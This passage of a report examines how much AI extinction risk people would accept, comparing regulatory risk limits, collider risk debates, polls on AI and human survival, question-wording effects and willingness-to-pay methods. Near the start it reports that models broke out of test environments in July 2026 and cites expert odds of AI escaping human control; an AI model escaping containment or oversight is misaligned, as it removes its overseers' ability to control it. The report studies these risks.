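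The institute's press release also wrongly says that 33% of respondents expected AI to escape human control within ten years. In the report, 33% is the median probability that respondents gave for this, which means a typical expert put the chance at one in three.

These participants are also a poor guide to what the public would accept. More than 93% had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. The benefit in the question was American leadership, which would have little appeal for people in other countries who would share the danger. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of advanced AI, supported the survey. On the other hand, the survey closed before OpenAI and others disclosed that their models had broken out of test environments in July 2026, and the lead author, Mariami Tkeshelashvili, is sure those incidents would have influenced the results.

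The project took part of its name from an earlier attempt to set a limit. In 1942, the physicist Arthur Compton had to consider whether an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. The novelist Pearl Buck wrote in 1959 that Compton had told her he would have stopped the work if the chance were above about three in a million, or roughly 7,000 expected deaths given the world's population at the time. Hans Bethe, who worked on the calculations, later said that Buck had misunderstood Compton and that the physicists had ruled the disaster out. If her account is right, Compton chose a limit for everyone on Earth and could not ask them because the bomb project was secret.

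### Limits that regulators already use

Regulators in other industries have written limits on the risk they will allow, and a survey could show these limits to respondents as a guide. The best-known limits come from the UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety.

| Limit | What it covers | How the regulator arrived at it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 per year (HSE) | The highest tolerable risk of death to a member of the public from an industrial hazard | A tenth of the limit for workers, which reflects the most dangerous occupations |
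| 1 in a million per year (HSE) | The risk below which the HSE does not usually ask for further improvements | Very low compared with the ordinary risks of life |
| 1 in a billion per flight hour (US and European aviation) | Each type of system failure that would cause a catastrophic crash | Calculated from past accident rates |
| About 1 in 2 million per year (US nuclear power) | The risk of prompt death from a reactor accident for an average person living nearby | A thousandth of the risk of death from all other accidents |

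The HSE developed its limits after a public inquiry into a proposed nuclear power station, Sizewell B. Frank Layfield, who led the inquiry, recommended in his 1987 report that the HSE publish guidance on tolerable risk. The HSE published it in 1988, revised it in 1992 after inviting comments, and extended the approach to industrial hazards in general in 2001. It distinguishes tolerable risks from acceptable ones. It defines tolerating a risk as a "willingness to live with a risk so as to secure certain benefits", in the confidence that someone is controlling it properly. A company whose risks fall between the two limits must still reduce them as far as is reasonably practicable.

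Aviation engineers based their limit on past accident rates. Serious accidents had happened about once in every million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them, or one in every 10 million hours. The engineers assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided this rate equally among them, which gave a limit of one per billion flight hours for each.

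None of these numbers came from a survey. The HSE and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission did invite public comments, and the commission also held workshops, but people who respond to such invitations are rarely typical of the public. Regulators mostly started from existing death rates, as Starr had done, so they share his assumption that people have accepted the risks they live with.

The limits are also a poor fit for extinction risk. A 1-in-10,000 yearly risk of extinction adds up to about 1% over a century, the same percentage that half of Australians refused. The superforecasters' forecasts imply that AI gives an average person a yearly risk of death of about 1 in 14,000. That is 3,900 times the toll from aviation, yet it falls just inside the HSE's upper limit. The HSE set that limit for the few people who live near a particular site and never intended it to allow a 1-in-10,000 chance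 of one accident killing the whole country.

The HSE has a separate and much stricter rule for accidents with many victims. It considers the risk of an accident killing 50 or more people at a single major site intolerable if it is above 1 in 5,000 per year. If the permitted probability falls in proportion to the number of deaths, the limit for killing 8 billion people is 1 in 800 billion per year. The superforecasters' estimate for AI-caused extinction is about 40 million times higher than that. The HSE didn't design the rule for extinction risks, but the calculation shows how much a pollster's choice of official limit matters.

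Comparisons between AI and regulated industries can also mix different kinds of disaster. Experts in a recent survey covered by UQ News (2026) thought that 5 of 24 categories of AI risk were more than 10% likely to cause catastrophic outcomes, even if society adopted pragmatic safety measures over the next five years. Neil Thompson, director of the research group MIT FutureTech, said that such risks would be "intolerable" in nuclear power and aviation. PPC Land, a trade publication, makes a similar comparison with American dam safety.

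In that survey, however, an outcome was catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, caused over $100 billion in financial damage, or severely harmed infrastructure, democracy or human rights. Hurricane Katrina would have met the financial criterion. Thompson is surely right that no aviation regulator would allow a 10% chance of a million deaths, but the 10% figures cover many outcomes that aviation limits were never meant to address.

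### The case of the particle colliders

In 1999, before Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State opened its Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, some people feared that it might produce a "strangelet", a hypothetical form of matter that could convert the Earth into more of itself. The laboratory's director asked a group of physicists to review the danger, and a team at the European laboratory CERN did its own study. Both groups pointed out that cosmic rays have produced similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Moon or the stars. The CERN team concluded that the chance of disaster was below 1 in 50 million.

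In his 2004 paper *A Critical Look at Risk Assessments for Global Catastrophes*, the physicist Adrian Kent argued that such a limit was not nearly reassuring enough. With 6 billion people alive, a 1-in-50-million chance of killing everyone comes to 120 expected deaths. The most cautious limit from the Brookhaven group allowed up to 60,000 expected deaths. Both figures were upper limits, and the true risk may have been zero, but Kent thought no laboratory would get permission for an experiment by arguing that it would kill at most 120 people.

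He then calculated that, to be consistent with existing policy on radiation, the risk of catastrophe should be no higher than about 1 in 10^15 per year, even if future generations counted for nothing. Giving weight to future lives would lower the limit further. Aaronson's 2% limit, also for a risk taken for the sake of knowledge, is about 20 trillion times higher. The reward Aaronson imagined was much greater than any single experiment could bring, but almost certainly not 20 trillion times greater.

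A defender of AI could accept Kent's limit for colliders and reject it for AI, because a collider saves no lives and AI might save a great many. That is a good reason for a higher limit, but how much higher depends on how many lives AI would save and whether people could get the same benefits more safely.

It may also be impossible to show that a technology meets a limit as strict as Kent's. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg argued in 2010 that any calculation of a tiny risk could contain a mistake. If a safety argument puts the risk at one in a million billion but has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being wrong, most of the risk probably comes from the chance that the argument is wrong. Collider physicists could cite billions of years of cosmic-ray collisions as evidence of safety, but AI developers have no comparable natural experiment. A respondent who sets a limit of one in a billion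 for AI may therefore be asking for a ban in practice.

### Who should choose the limit for AI

Kent suggested that society agree on acceptable limits well before anyone proposes a dangerous experiment, and that experts with no stake in the work join the debate. Standard risk management has a similar order. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), an organisation first decides what risk is acceptable, then analyses the risk, and then compares the two. If a company chose its limit after measuring its model's risk, it could choose one that the model already met. Ziosi and colleagues warn that AI companies' emerging safety practices are often out of line with established risk management and may even undermine it.

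AI companies currently decide for themselves, for the most part, how much risk is acceptable. Developers who sign the European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI must state and justify their criteria for deciding whether a severe risk is acceptable, but the code sets no maximum probability. In nuclear power and aviation, by contrast, a regulator sets the target and the company must show that it meets it.

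The public seems to prefer something closer to the nuclear and aviation model. The Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) asked 2,000 American adults who should determine whether and how companies develop advanced AI. International scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations ranked highest, followed by technology companies. People who knew least about AI's current abilities put the companies first. In the Queensland survey, only 23% trusted technology companies to ensure that AI is safe. But respondents who want a regulator to decide have not said what it should decide, and some may want to delegate because they don't feel able to choose a number.

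Governments may have to act before anyone agrees on how much risk is acceptable. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU will restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. An official who blocks a release on those grounds has judged its risk too high, even if the government has not published a limit.

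Because their participants disagreed so much about acceptable risk, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues suggest avoiding a numerical limit. They think it may be more urgent to decide which actions should be off limits whatever the odds. Such rules are easier to agree on and enforce. In the same survey, 96% of participants said that humans, not AI, should make any decision to use nuclear weapons. A question about percentages is unlikely to produce that much agreement. People would still have to judge probabilities under this rule, because an AI system could give a president a false warning of an attack, and someone would have to decide how often to allow that.

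## Opinion polls on AI and human survival

Opinion polls on AI usually ask how worried people are, how likely a disaster seems, or what the government should do about it. They rarely ask how large a risk people would accept. The size of the worried majority depends heavily on the question, so even a large one is weak evidence that the public finds the risk unacceptable.

Several pollsters questioned Americans within about a month in autumn 2026, so their polls make a good comparison. Coxon had just resigned from Anthropic, and Amodei had called for AI companies to slow down. *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) and *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) both report the results of a poll by the firm Public First for the news site Politico. CBS News published its own poll in *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), as did Quinnipiac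 University Poll in *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) describes a survey by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC.

| Poll | When and how | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politico / Public First | 13–15 September, 2,064 adults, online | How great is the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity? (paraphrased) | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate, 22% very small or none |
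| CBS News | Published 18 September | Will AI act on its own to harm people, and how fast should development go? (paraphrased) | Most worry that it will, and want to slow development but not stop it |
| Quinnipiac | Published 30 September | "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" | 38% very, 35% somewhat, 14% not so concerned, 11% not at all |
| AP-NORC | Published 8 October | Is AI developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right speed? (paraphrased) | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |

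Quinnipiac's question is easy to say yes to because it asks about future systems that "could potentially threaten" survival. A person can be somewhat concerned about that while thinking extinction very unlikely. YouGov's regular question is more definite because it asks about AI ending humanity. In YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, from the same month, 44% of conservatives and 61% of liberals were concerned, and even the figure for liberals was 12 points below Quinnipiac's for all adults.

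YouGov's polls showed a similar gap three years earlier. According to WIOD's *Most Americans Concerned About Rapid Artificial Intelligence Growth* (2023), 75% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans told YouGov that AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race. When YouGov asked that year about AI ending the human race, only 43% to 46% were concerned. Quinnipiac's 73% is poor evidence that alarm has grown since 2023, because a question about what AI "could" do already produced figures that high.

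The 73% also covers more than one kind of danger. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. Some of those concerned about survival may have been thinking of a terrorist with an AI-designed virus, and limiting how independently AI systems can act would not reassure them much.

In the Politico poll, 63% saw at least a moderate risk, but it is unclear what they understood "moderate" to mean. One person might use the word for a 1% chance of extinction because the outcome is so bad, and another for a 30% chance. The answers of the 17% who chose "almost certain" are also hard to interpret, because some may have meant that AI will almost certainly destroy humanity, and others only that it almost certainly *could*.

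Some respondents may also have answered carelessly. In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) left out polls that recruit from online panels anyone can join. He cites one such poll in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, compared with 3% when the Pew Research Center asked a randomly recruited panel the same question. Careless answers inflate support most for extreme views that few people really hold.

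### Slowing down and stopping

These polls give different impressions of how many Americans want AI development to stop. In the Politico poll, 48% said AI is "good enough" and favoured a pause to reduce the risks, while 31% wanted development to continue for its benefits. Quinnipiac offered four options, and only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated, while 47% wanted them to slow down. Many people who prefer slowing down probably choose a pause when the only alternative is to continue development.

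Quinnipiac also found that 86% support making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". Pollsters add such clauses to check whether people still support a policy once they hear its downside. But 77% of Quinnipiac's respondents wanted development to slow down or stop, so most would have seen slower development as a benefit. A harder test would be to mention a downside that people care about, such as a ten-year wait for a cancer treatment.

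The Politico figures provide weak evidence about tolerance. Since 63% saw at least a moderate risk and 48% wanted a pause, at least 15% saw such a risk and did not choose a pause. Some of them may accept the risk in exchange for the benefits. Others may think a pause wouldn't work, or may have been undecided.

### Naming AI as a cause of extinction

Far fewer people name AI unprompted. Elsey and Moss (2024, *British public perception of existential risks*) asked 1,452 British adults in July and August 2024 to list the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. They estimate that 9% of the British public would name AI, compared with 58% for climate change and 42% for nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction. The newest American figure comes from a survey of 300 people by the Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns for awareness of such risks. In that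 survey, 24% put AI among their three most likely causes.

| Task | Share pointing to AI |
|---|---|
| Name three likely causes of extinction (Britain, 2024) | 9% |
| Name three likely causes of extinction (US, latest survey) | 24% |
| Choose up to three causes from a list (Britain, 2023) | 17% |
| Choose the single most likely cause from a list (US, 2023) | 4% |
| Say how concerned you are that AI will end the human race (US, April 2023) | 46% |
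| Say how concerned you are that AI could threaten human survival (US, September 2026) | 73% |

The British comparison probably understates how much a list increases mentions of AI. Nearly everyone in the survey without a list gave three causes, while people choosing from YouGov's list seem to have picked about two, so most major causes were named by a larger share of people without the list. Climate change, for instance, got 58% without the list and 38% with it, whereas AI got 9% without it and 17% with it. Elsey and Moss suggest that some people find AI plausible as a cause but don't think of it themselves, while others think of it but worry about looking silly. A printed list removes that worry.

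Naming any specific danger may have a similar effect. In March 2026, 41% of respondents to a YouGov poll were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. Nuclear weapons are a technology, and in 2023 about 70% of Americans were concerned that those would end the human race. Many people who read "a technology" probably didn't think of nuclear weapons, though opinion may also have changed in the three years between the polls.

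Neither asking people to name extinction risks nor asking them for probabilities gives the true level of concern. Someone who names nuclear war, climate change and a pandemic but not AI may still put the chance of extinction from AI at 10%, and someone who names AI may think every extinction risk is tiny. The Existential Risk Observatory, which asks people to name risks, calls its method rough and reports that some participants didn't take the questions seriously. But it prefers this method to asking for probabilities because many people gave a number for AI, sometimes a high one, even if they didn't see AI as an extinction risk.

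Most people who don't think of AI as a cause of extinction have presumably never considered how much of that risk they would accept. If a survey asks them for a limit, they will have to work one out on the spot.

### How the answer options change the result

Some people tend to agree with whatever statement they read, a tendency psychologists call acquiescence. In an American experiment from the 1970s, Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser found that about 60% of people agreed that individuals are more to blame for crime than social conditions. About 57% of another group agreed that social conditions are more to blame than individuals. At least some people must therefore have been ready to agree with either statement.

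An AI poll from June 2023 appears to show a much smaller effect. The research group Rethink Priorities (2023) showed 2,407 Americans a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war. It asked each person both whether they agreed with the statement and whether they supported it.

| | In favour | Against | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
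| Agree or disagree | 59% | 26% | 12% |
| Support or oppose | 58% | 22% | 18% |

This doesn't rule out acquiescence, because someone inclined to say yes could say yes to both versions. A better test would give half the sample the opposite statement, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should not be a global priority, and see how many agree.

The labels on a scale make a larger difference. In an earlier poll from April 2023, Rethink Priorities (2023) asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction. Nine percent of respondents considered it at least "moderately likely" within 10 years, and 22% within 50 years. YouGov had recently asked a similar question with no deadline, and 44% called extinction from AI "very" or "somewhat" likely. Having no deadline should produce higher answers, but "somewhat likely" is also a weaker phrase than "moderately likely".

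Polls can give opposite impressions depending on whether people answer in words or numbers. Two thirds of Americans chose "not at all likely" in April, but when Rethink Priorities asked for a percentage in June, the median was 15%. The June question covered the whole period to 2100, which explains some of the increase. People also seem to use "not at all likely" for chances well above zero, since only 13% gave a probability of zero. A pollster who asks whether a risk is "acceptable" should expect people to use that word just as loosely.

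Small changes in wording can shift results even when the same people answer both questions. In a mid-2025 poll, 35% of Americans considered AI generally a good thing, but only 18% thought it was having a positive impact on the world (Civiqs, 2025). Some respondents may have judged AI's potential in the first question and its effects so far in the second.

A middle option reduces the positive share more than the negative share. In March 2026 Quinnipiac asked whether AI would do more good or more harm in people's daily lives, and 34% said good and 55% said harm. Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* reports that when Americans could call AI's impact on society mixed, a majority did, leaving 10% positive and 35% negative. Pew's question about feelings also had a middle option, and 37% said they were "equally concerned and excited", 9% more excited and 52% more concerned. The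 ratio of negative to positive answers was 1.6 to 1 for Quinnipiac, 3.5 to 1 for Ipsos and nearly 6 to 1 for Pew. The three questions were about different things, so the middle option can't explain all of the difference between these ratios.

Questions about acceptable risk have a natural middle answer, such as "it depends on the benefits". If a pollster leaves it out, people who would have chosen it have to accept or reject the risk outright.

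A "not sure" option may reduce the shares for some answers more than others. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports a February survey in which 63% said too quickly, 19% about right and 2% too slowly, while 16% were not sure. The AP-NORC poll in October found almost the same share for "too fast", but higher shares for "about right" and "too slow". If Pew had pressed its undecided respondents to choose, most might have picked one of those two answers, though the polls were eight months apart.

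The "not sure" option helps explain why YouGov's figures on survival are lower than Quinnipiac's. About 13% of YouGov's respondents in April 2023 were not sure, while about 2% of Quinnipiac's gave no answer. If YouGov had left out the undecided, its 46% would have become 53%, still 20 points below Quinnipiac's figure. Most of the difference must therefore come from other factors, such as the question wording and the poll date.

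### Earlier questions, rival countries and sponsors

An earlier question can change how people answer a later one. In a classic 1948 example, pollsters asked Americans whether the United States should let in reporters from communist countries. Only 37% said yes when this question came first. When it followed a question about whether the Soviet Union should let in American reporters, 73% said yes, presumably because refusing would then have seemed unfair.

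The nearest measurement of question order's effect for AI comes from an experiment by Coleman and colleagues, in which asking first about the destruction of a city halved the required likelihood for extinction. Rethink Priorities randomized the order of its agree and support questions, which keeps the order from biasing the totals but doesn't show how large its effect was. A question about acceptable risk would probably get stricter answers after ten questions about rogue AI than after ten about new medicines.

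Pollsters can also mention a rival country. President Trump has opposed a slowdown because he fears that China would gain an advantage, and a question that repeats this argument should make slowing down less popular, though it is unclear by how much. Ortutay and Sanders report that about 8 in 10 Americans think it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly under half say the same about competing with China. But people rated each aim separately, so they could call both extremely important without saying which they would give up.

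To measure how mentioning China affects support for slowing down AI, a pollster could ask one group whether AI companies should slow down, and a second group whether they should slow down even if Chinese companies do not. Adding that condition would be emphasis framing. A third group could be asked about an agreement that slowed down both countries. If support fell in the second group but recovered in the third, people were probably worried about losing a race and not about losing the benefits of AI.

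A poll's sponsor can influence the result by choosing the questions, or by publishing only the answers it likes. Respondents who know who the sponsor is may also try to please it. None of the AI polls described here isolates the effect of sponsorship, but comparisons between organisations show how much their choices can matter in general. In January 2023, Monmouth University found that 55% of Americans favoured a federal agency to regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Three months later, Rethink Priorities asked a very similar question and estimated 70%.

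The two organisations' results differed even more on whether AI would do more good or more harm. Monmouth found that 9% expected more good than harm, compared with 48% in the Rethink Priorities poll. Monmouth had described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", which may have made people imagine something hostile, but the polls also used different samples and answer options.

A 2023 open letter called for a pause in some AI research, and polls differed on how many people supported it. YouGov tried three wordings and found 58% to 61% in favour, while Rethink Priorities found 51%. Rethink Priorities had tried to make its question more neutral by mentioning that other technology leaders disagreed. This probably doesn't fully explain the gap, because YouGov found 60% support with a wording that also included an opposing view.

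### Motivating people and measuring what they tolerate

Campaigners also use surveys to find out which arguments make people act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages about AI on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least persuasive in each set. The aim was to find messages that would get people to sign a petition or contact a politician.

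Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk scored lowest overall and ranked last or second-to-last in most groups, although they came fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that campaigners should talk about jobs and children instead.

The method only ranks messages against each other, so one theme would have come last even if all 18 messages had been very persuasive. With three messages per theme, a single unpopular one can also greatly lower the theme's result, as one about an AI therapist did for mental health. The researchers work for campaigning and communications organisations and argue at length that talk of extinction puts people off, so an independent repetition would be useful. The test also took place almost a year before the warnings of September 2026.

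Even a perfect version of this test would not measure how much risk people will accept. Someone might refuse any risk of extinction but not sign a petition against it because they doubt it would help. Someone else might campaign to protect their job from AI and still accept a 1% extinction risk for a cure for cancer. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid messages about extinction because thinking about death makes them anxious. If so, the low score may partly reflect fear rather than acceptance of the risk.

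Voters' priorities are just as hard to interpret. In the June 2026 poll by The Argument, 27% of voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, and 6% made AI one of their top two issues. Only about 2% did both, so most voters who prioritised AI did not think extinction was likely. Voters who expected extinction were only slightly more likely to prioritise AI than other voters (roughly 7% against 5%).

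The political message-testing firm Engagious (2026) found that respondents supported six AI safety policies whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. Support for such policies is therefore a poor guide to how much extinction risk people perceive, and a worse guide to how much they would accept.

### What has changed since 2023

Researchers need to ask the same question at different times to distinguish a change of opinion from a change of wording. Dreksler and colleagues listed the lack of good tracking studies among the main gaps in research on attitudes to AI, but a few series exist. YouGov began one with 20,810 people in April 2023 (YouGov, 2023) and continued it that November with 1,989 people (YouGov, 2023). MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports a later survey with the same wording. The longest series is in Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown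 more concerned about AI over time* (2026), and Semafor reports another from Gallup and Bentley University.

| Repeated question | Results |
|---|---|
| Concerned that AI will end the human race (YouGov wording) | 46% in April 2023, 43% in November 2023, 36% in late 2024 |
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life (Pew) | 37% in 2021, 38% in 2022, 52% in 2023, 51% in 2024, 50% in 2025, 52% in 2026 |
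| AI does more harm than good (Gallup and Bentley) | 31% in 2025, nearly 40% in 2026 |
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac) | 55% in March 2026, 53% in September 2026 |
| Name AI among three likely causes of extinction (Existential Risk Observatory) | 7% in December 2022, 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024, 24% in the latest survey |

General unease about AI jumped between 2022 and 2023, as chatbots became popular, and has barely changed since on Pew's measure. But concern about extinction fell between 2023 and late 2024, even as more people named AI as a possible cause. Awareness can evidently rise while worry falls, for example if people hear about the danger for the first time and decide it is exaggerated.

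Concern about extinction then rose again during 2025, according to YouGov (2025). By September 2026, 61% of liberals were concerned, up from 42% in 2023, while the share of conservatives had hardly changed, from 45% to 44%. Who gives the warning may partly explain this divide. In an earlier round of its research, Engagious told people to worry because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had issued warnings. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

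The effect of the September 2026 warnings is harder to judge. Quinnipiac's question about harm in daily life gave almost the same result before and after them. This is only weak evidence that the warnings had little effect, because people can become more afraid of extinction without expecting AI to do more harm in their daily lives. YouGov's question would be a better test if the company asked it every month.

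### Which results survive a change of wording

The best evidence for a stable opinion comes from Roser, who compared five American surveys from 2026, all with random samples and different questions. In every survey, more people were negative about AI than positive. Strong feelings were also mostly negative. In an October survey by Ipsos, 17% called AI "extremely bad" for society and 2% called it "extremely good".

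Majorities also think AI is moving too fast, whether or not polls offer a "not sure" option. YouGov (2026) found that 71% said so in early May, and about 65% did when asked a similar question three weeks later, estimated from the results for each party. Large majorities want safety rules, though estimates of their size vary by 15 points or more.

Estimates of the share of Americans who fear for human survival vary widely. Polls put it at 36% in late 2024 and 73% in September 2026, and differences in wording probably account for much of that gap. Estimates of the share who want AI development to stop ranged from 30% to 48% in September 2026.

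The gap between the parties also depends on the question. In Pew's June survey, 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans were more concerned than excited. In the Politico poll, 70% of Kamala Harris voters and 60% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk to humanity, and equal shares of the two groups chose "almost certain". YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reported a wider gap, with 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans calling the risks of AI "very serious".

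The stable poll results all concern the direction of change people want: most Americans would like AI to be slower and safer than it is. A government could reasonably cite these results to support mandatory safety tests. The results would not help it decide whether to approve a system that passed those tests but still had a 1-in-10,000 chance of ending humanity, because a person who wants AI to be safer might accept or refuse that risk.

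## Payments, compensation and votes

Polls show that most Americans want AI to be safer, but not what they would give up for it. Economists try to find out by asking people to trade safety against money or other benefits. In contingent valuation, respondents state the most they would pay for something that nobody sells, such as a lower chance of an epidemic. This amount is their willingness to pay. Researchers can also ask what is the least money people would take to put up with a loss or a danger, which is their willingness to accept.

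A choice experiment estimates prices indirectly. Respondents choose between packages that differ in several features, including cost, and researchers work out how much each feature influenced the choices. Suppose that cutting a household's tax by $200 raises a package's popularity as much as cutting the risk of an epidemic by one percentage point. The researchers would infer that people value that reduction in risk at $200.

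### The price of a small risk

If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average. Economists call this figure the value of a statistical life. It doesn't mean anyone would sell their life for that amount. American government agencies use figures of about this size to decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. Many estimates come from the extra wages workers get for dangerous jobs. Like Starr's use of accident data, these estimates depend on the assumption that behaviour reveals which risks people accept.

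The same rate implies that a person would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of death. The Stanford economist Jones (2025) notes in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* that this is more than annual US GDP per person, about $85,000. Avoiding a 10% risk would cost $1 million. Many people could not raise such sums. A woman with $50,000 who would pay all of it to avoid a 1% risk seems to value her life at $5 million. If she would also pay all of it to avoid a 10% risk, she seems to value her life at only $500,000, because she has no more money to offer.

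Willingness to accept has a different limit, which is that no payment may be enough when death is nearly certain. Someone might take $1,000 to run a 1-in-10,000 risk of death and several hundred thousand dollars to run a 1% risk, but if death were nearly certain, she would almost certainly not live to spend the money. She might still accept it to leave to her children, but in an extinction they would die too.

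### Answers that ignore the size of the risk

People's actual answers often don't follow this arithmetic, even for risks they could afford to avoid. For *Willingness to pay for health gains from an international integrated early warning*, Perry-Duxbury, Himmler and colleagues (2022) surveyed about 3,000 people in six European countries about a system for detecting disease outbreaks. In some scenarios the system cut the chance of infection from 4% to 2%, and in others from 60% to 20%, a reduction 20 times as large. Infection meant a year of poor health in some scenarios and immediate death in others. Yet the average amount people were willing to pay was always between about €17 and €24 a month. The average was €21.80 in an earlier question that gave no information about how much the system would improve health.

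People offered an average of €24.23 a month to cut a 60% chance of death to 20%. Even if they paid this for 40 years, it would come to only about €29,000 per death prevented. That is too low to be what they think a life is worth, so they probably named an amount that seemed reasonable for a public health programme, whatever it achieved.

Perry-Duxbury and colleagues may also have lowered the averages by discarding unusually high answers, about 3% to 5% of the total in each scenario. Researchers often do this to remove careless answers, but it can also remove serious ones, such as that of a person who would give up most of her income to avoid a 60% chance of death.

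People also tend to say they would pay more than they actually do. In 2005, James Murphy and colleagues compared the two amounts in 28 studies. The median ratio of stated to actual payments was 1.35, but some very large ratios raised the average to 2.6.

### Paying to avoid a risk and being paid to take it

In 1987, W. Kip Viscusi, Wesley Magat and Joel Huber asked people about a household insecticide that caused two kinds of injury, each at a rate of 15 per 10,000 cans sold. People without young children said they would pay an average of $3.78 more per can to eliminate both risks. The researchers also asked how much cheaper the product would have to be if each risk rose by 1 in 10,000, and 77% said they would not buy it at any price.

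Across 45 studies that John Horowitz and Kenneth McConnell reviewed in 2002, willingness to accept was on average about seven times willingness to pay. The ratio was about 3 for ordinary goods and 10 for health and safety. One explanation is that people mind losing something more than they enjoy gaining it. Another, from the economist Michael Hanemann, is that the gap can be enormous even for people with consistent preferences if nothing they could buy would replace what they lose. Both explanations suggest a very large gap for human survival.

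The choice between the two questions also depends on whether people have a right not to face the risk. Asking the public how much compensation it would accept for a risk from AI implies that they do, while asking what it would pay to avoid the risk implies that companies may impose it unless someone pays them to stop.

Some respondents reject the idea of paying. In the European survey, between 6% and 17% of people, depending on the scenario, offered nothing and gave reasons such as outbreaks being the government's job. Perry-Duxbury and colleagues left out these protest answers, as researchers usually do, because people who give them may still value safety. In a survey about AI extinction, many people might refuse to pay because they think the companies should stop creating the danger. Leaving out their answers would make the public look more willing to bargain than it is.

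### An oil spill and an argument about method

The dispute over contingent valuation became fierce after the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil off Alaska in 1989. Economists working for the state estimated from a survey that Americans would pay at least $2.8 billion to prevent a similar spill. Exxon funded studies critical of the method. In the best-known of these studies, people offered an average of $80 to save 2,000 birds from dying in oil ponds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000.

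The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which was writing rules for assessing such damage, asked six experts whether the method was reliable. They included the Nobel-winning economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow, and Howard Schuman, who had tested how readily people agree with statements about the causes of crime. The panel concluded in its *Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation* (Arrow, Solow and colleagues, 1993) that carefully conducted surveys could give courts and officials a starting point.

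The panel preferred in-person interviews. It also preferred a yes-or-no vote on a stated cost, because people rarely have to come up with a price themselves. It wanted interviewers to describe the damage accurately, remind people what else they could do with the money, let them decline to answer, and ask why they voted as they did. It recommended asking about willingness to pay because that was the more cautious choice. It considered a survey unreliable if many people refused to take part, if they did not understand or believe the scenario, or if their answers did not vary enough with the size of the damage.

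*Was the NOAA Panel Correct about Contingent Valuation* (Carson, Hanemann and colleagues, 1996) defended the method against the charge that people ignore the size of what they are buying. Defenders of the method also argued that respondents in the bird study had read that even 200,000 birds were only about 2% of the population, so those who cared about the survival of the species had little reason to pay more for the larger number.

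Critics still wanted a stricter test, in which the prices people put on the parts add up to the price they put on the whole. One critic, the economist Jerry Hausman, wrote in 2012 that he had gone from thinking the method dubious to thinking it hopeless. In 2015, William Desvousges, Kristy Mathews and Kenneth Train applied the stricter test to a survey about cleaning up a river and lake, and the parts came to about three times the whole. The OECD says that researchers now know much more about designing such surveys, but that the main debate is still whether the surveys are valid.

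The critics are right that the usual test is too easy for extinction risk. People pass it if they would pay more to remove a larger risk, even if they would pay only slightly more. A group that offered $100 to remove a one-in-a-million risk and $110 to remove a 1% risk would pass if the sample was large enough, though the second risk is 10,000 times the first. It might be harder to meet the condition that people believe the scenario, because many would doubt that a tax could make AI safer.

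### Jones's model of growth and extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) uses a model rather than a survey to calculate how much extinction risk the benefits of AI would justify. The model compares a world without AI, where consumption per person grows by 2% a year, with one where AI makes consumption grow much faster but might immediately kill everyone. A hypothetical planner adds up the well-being, or utility, of everyone who will live in each world, giving later years less weight.

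Jones sets the utility of extinction at zero. If *U*₀ is total utility without AI, *U*₁ is total utility if AI goes well and *δ* is the chance of extinction, the planner should use AI when (1 − *δ*)*U*₁ is greater than *U*₀. The highest acceptable risk is therefore

*δ*\* = 1 − *U*₀ / *U*₁

If AI would raise total utility from 95 to 100, for instance, the planner would accept a risk of up to 5%.

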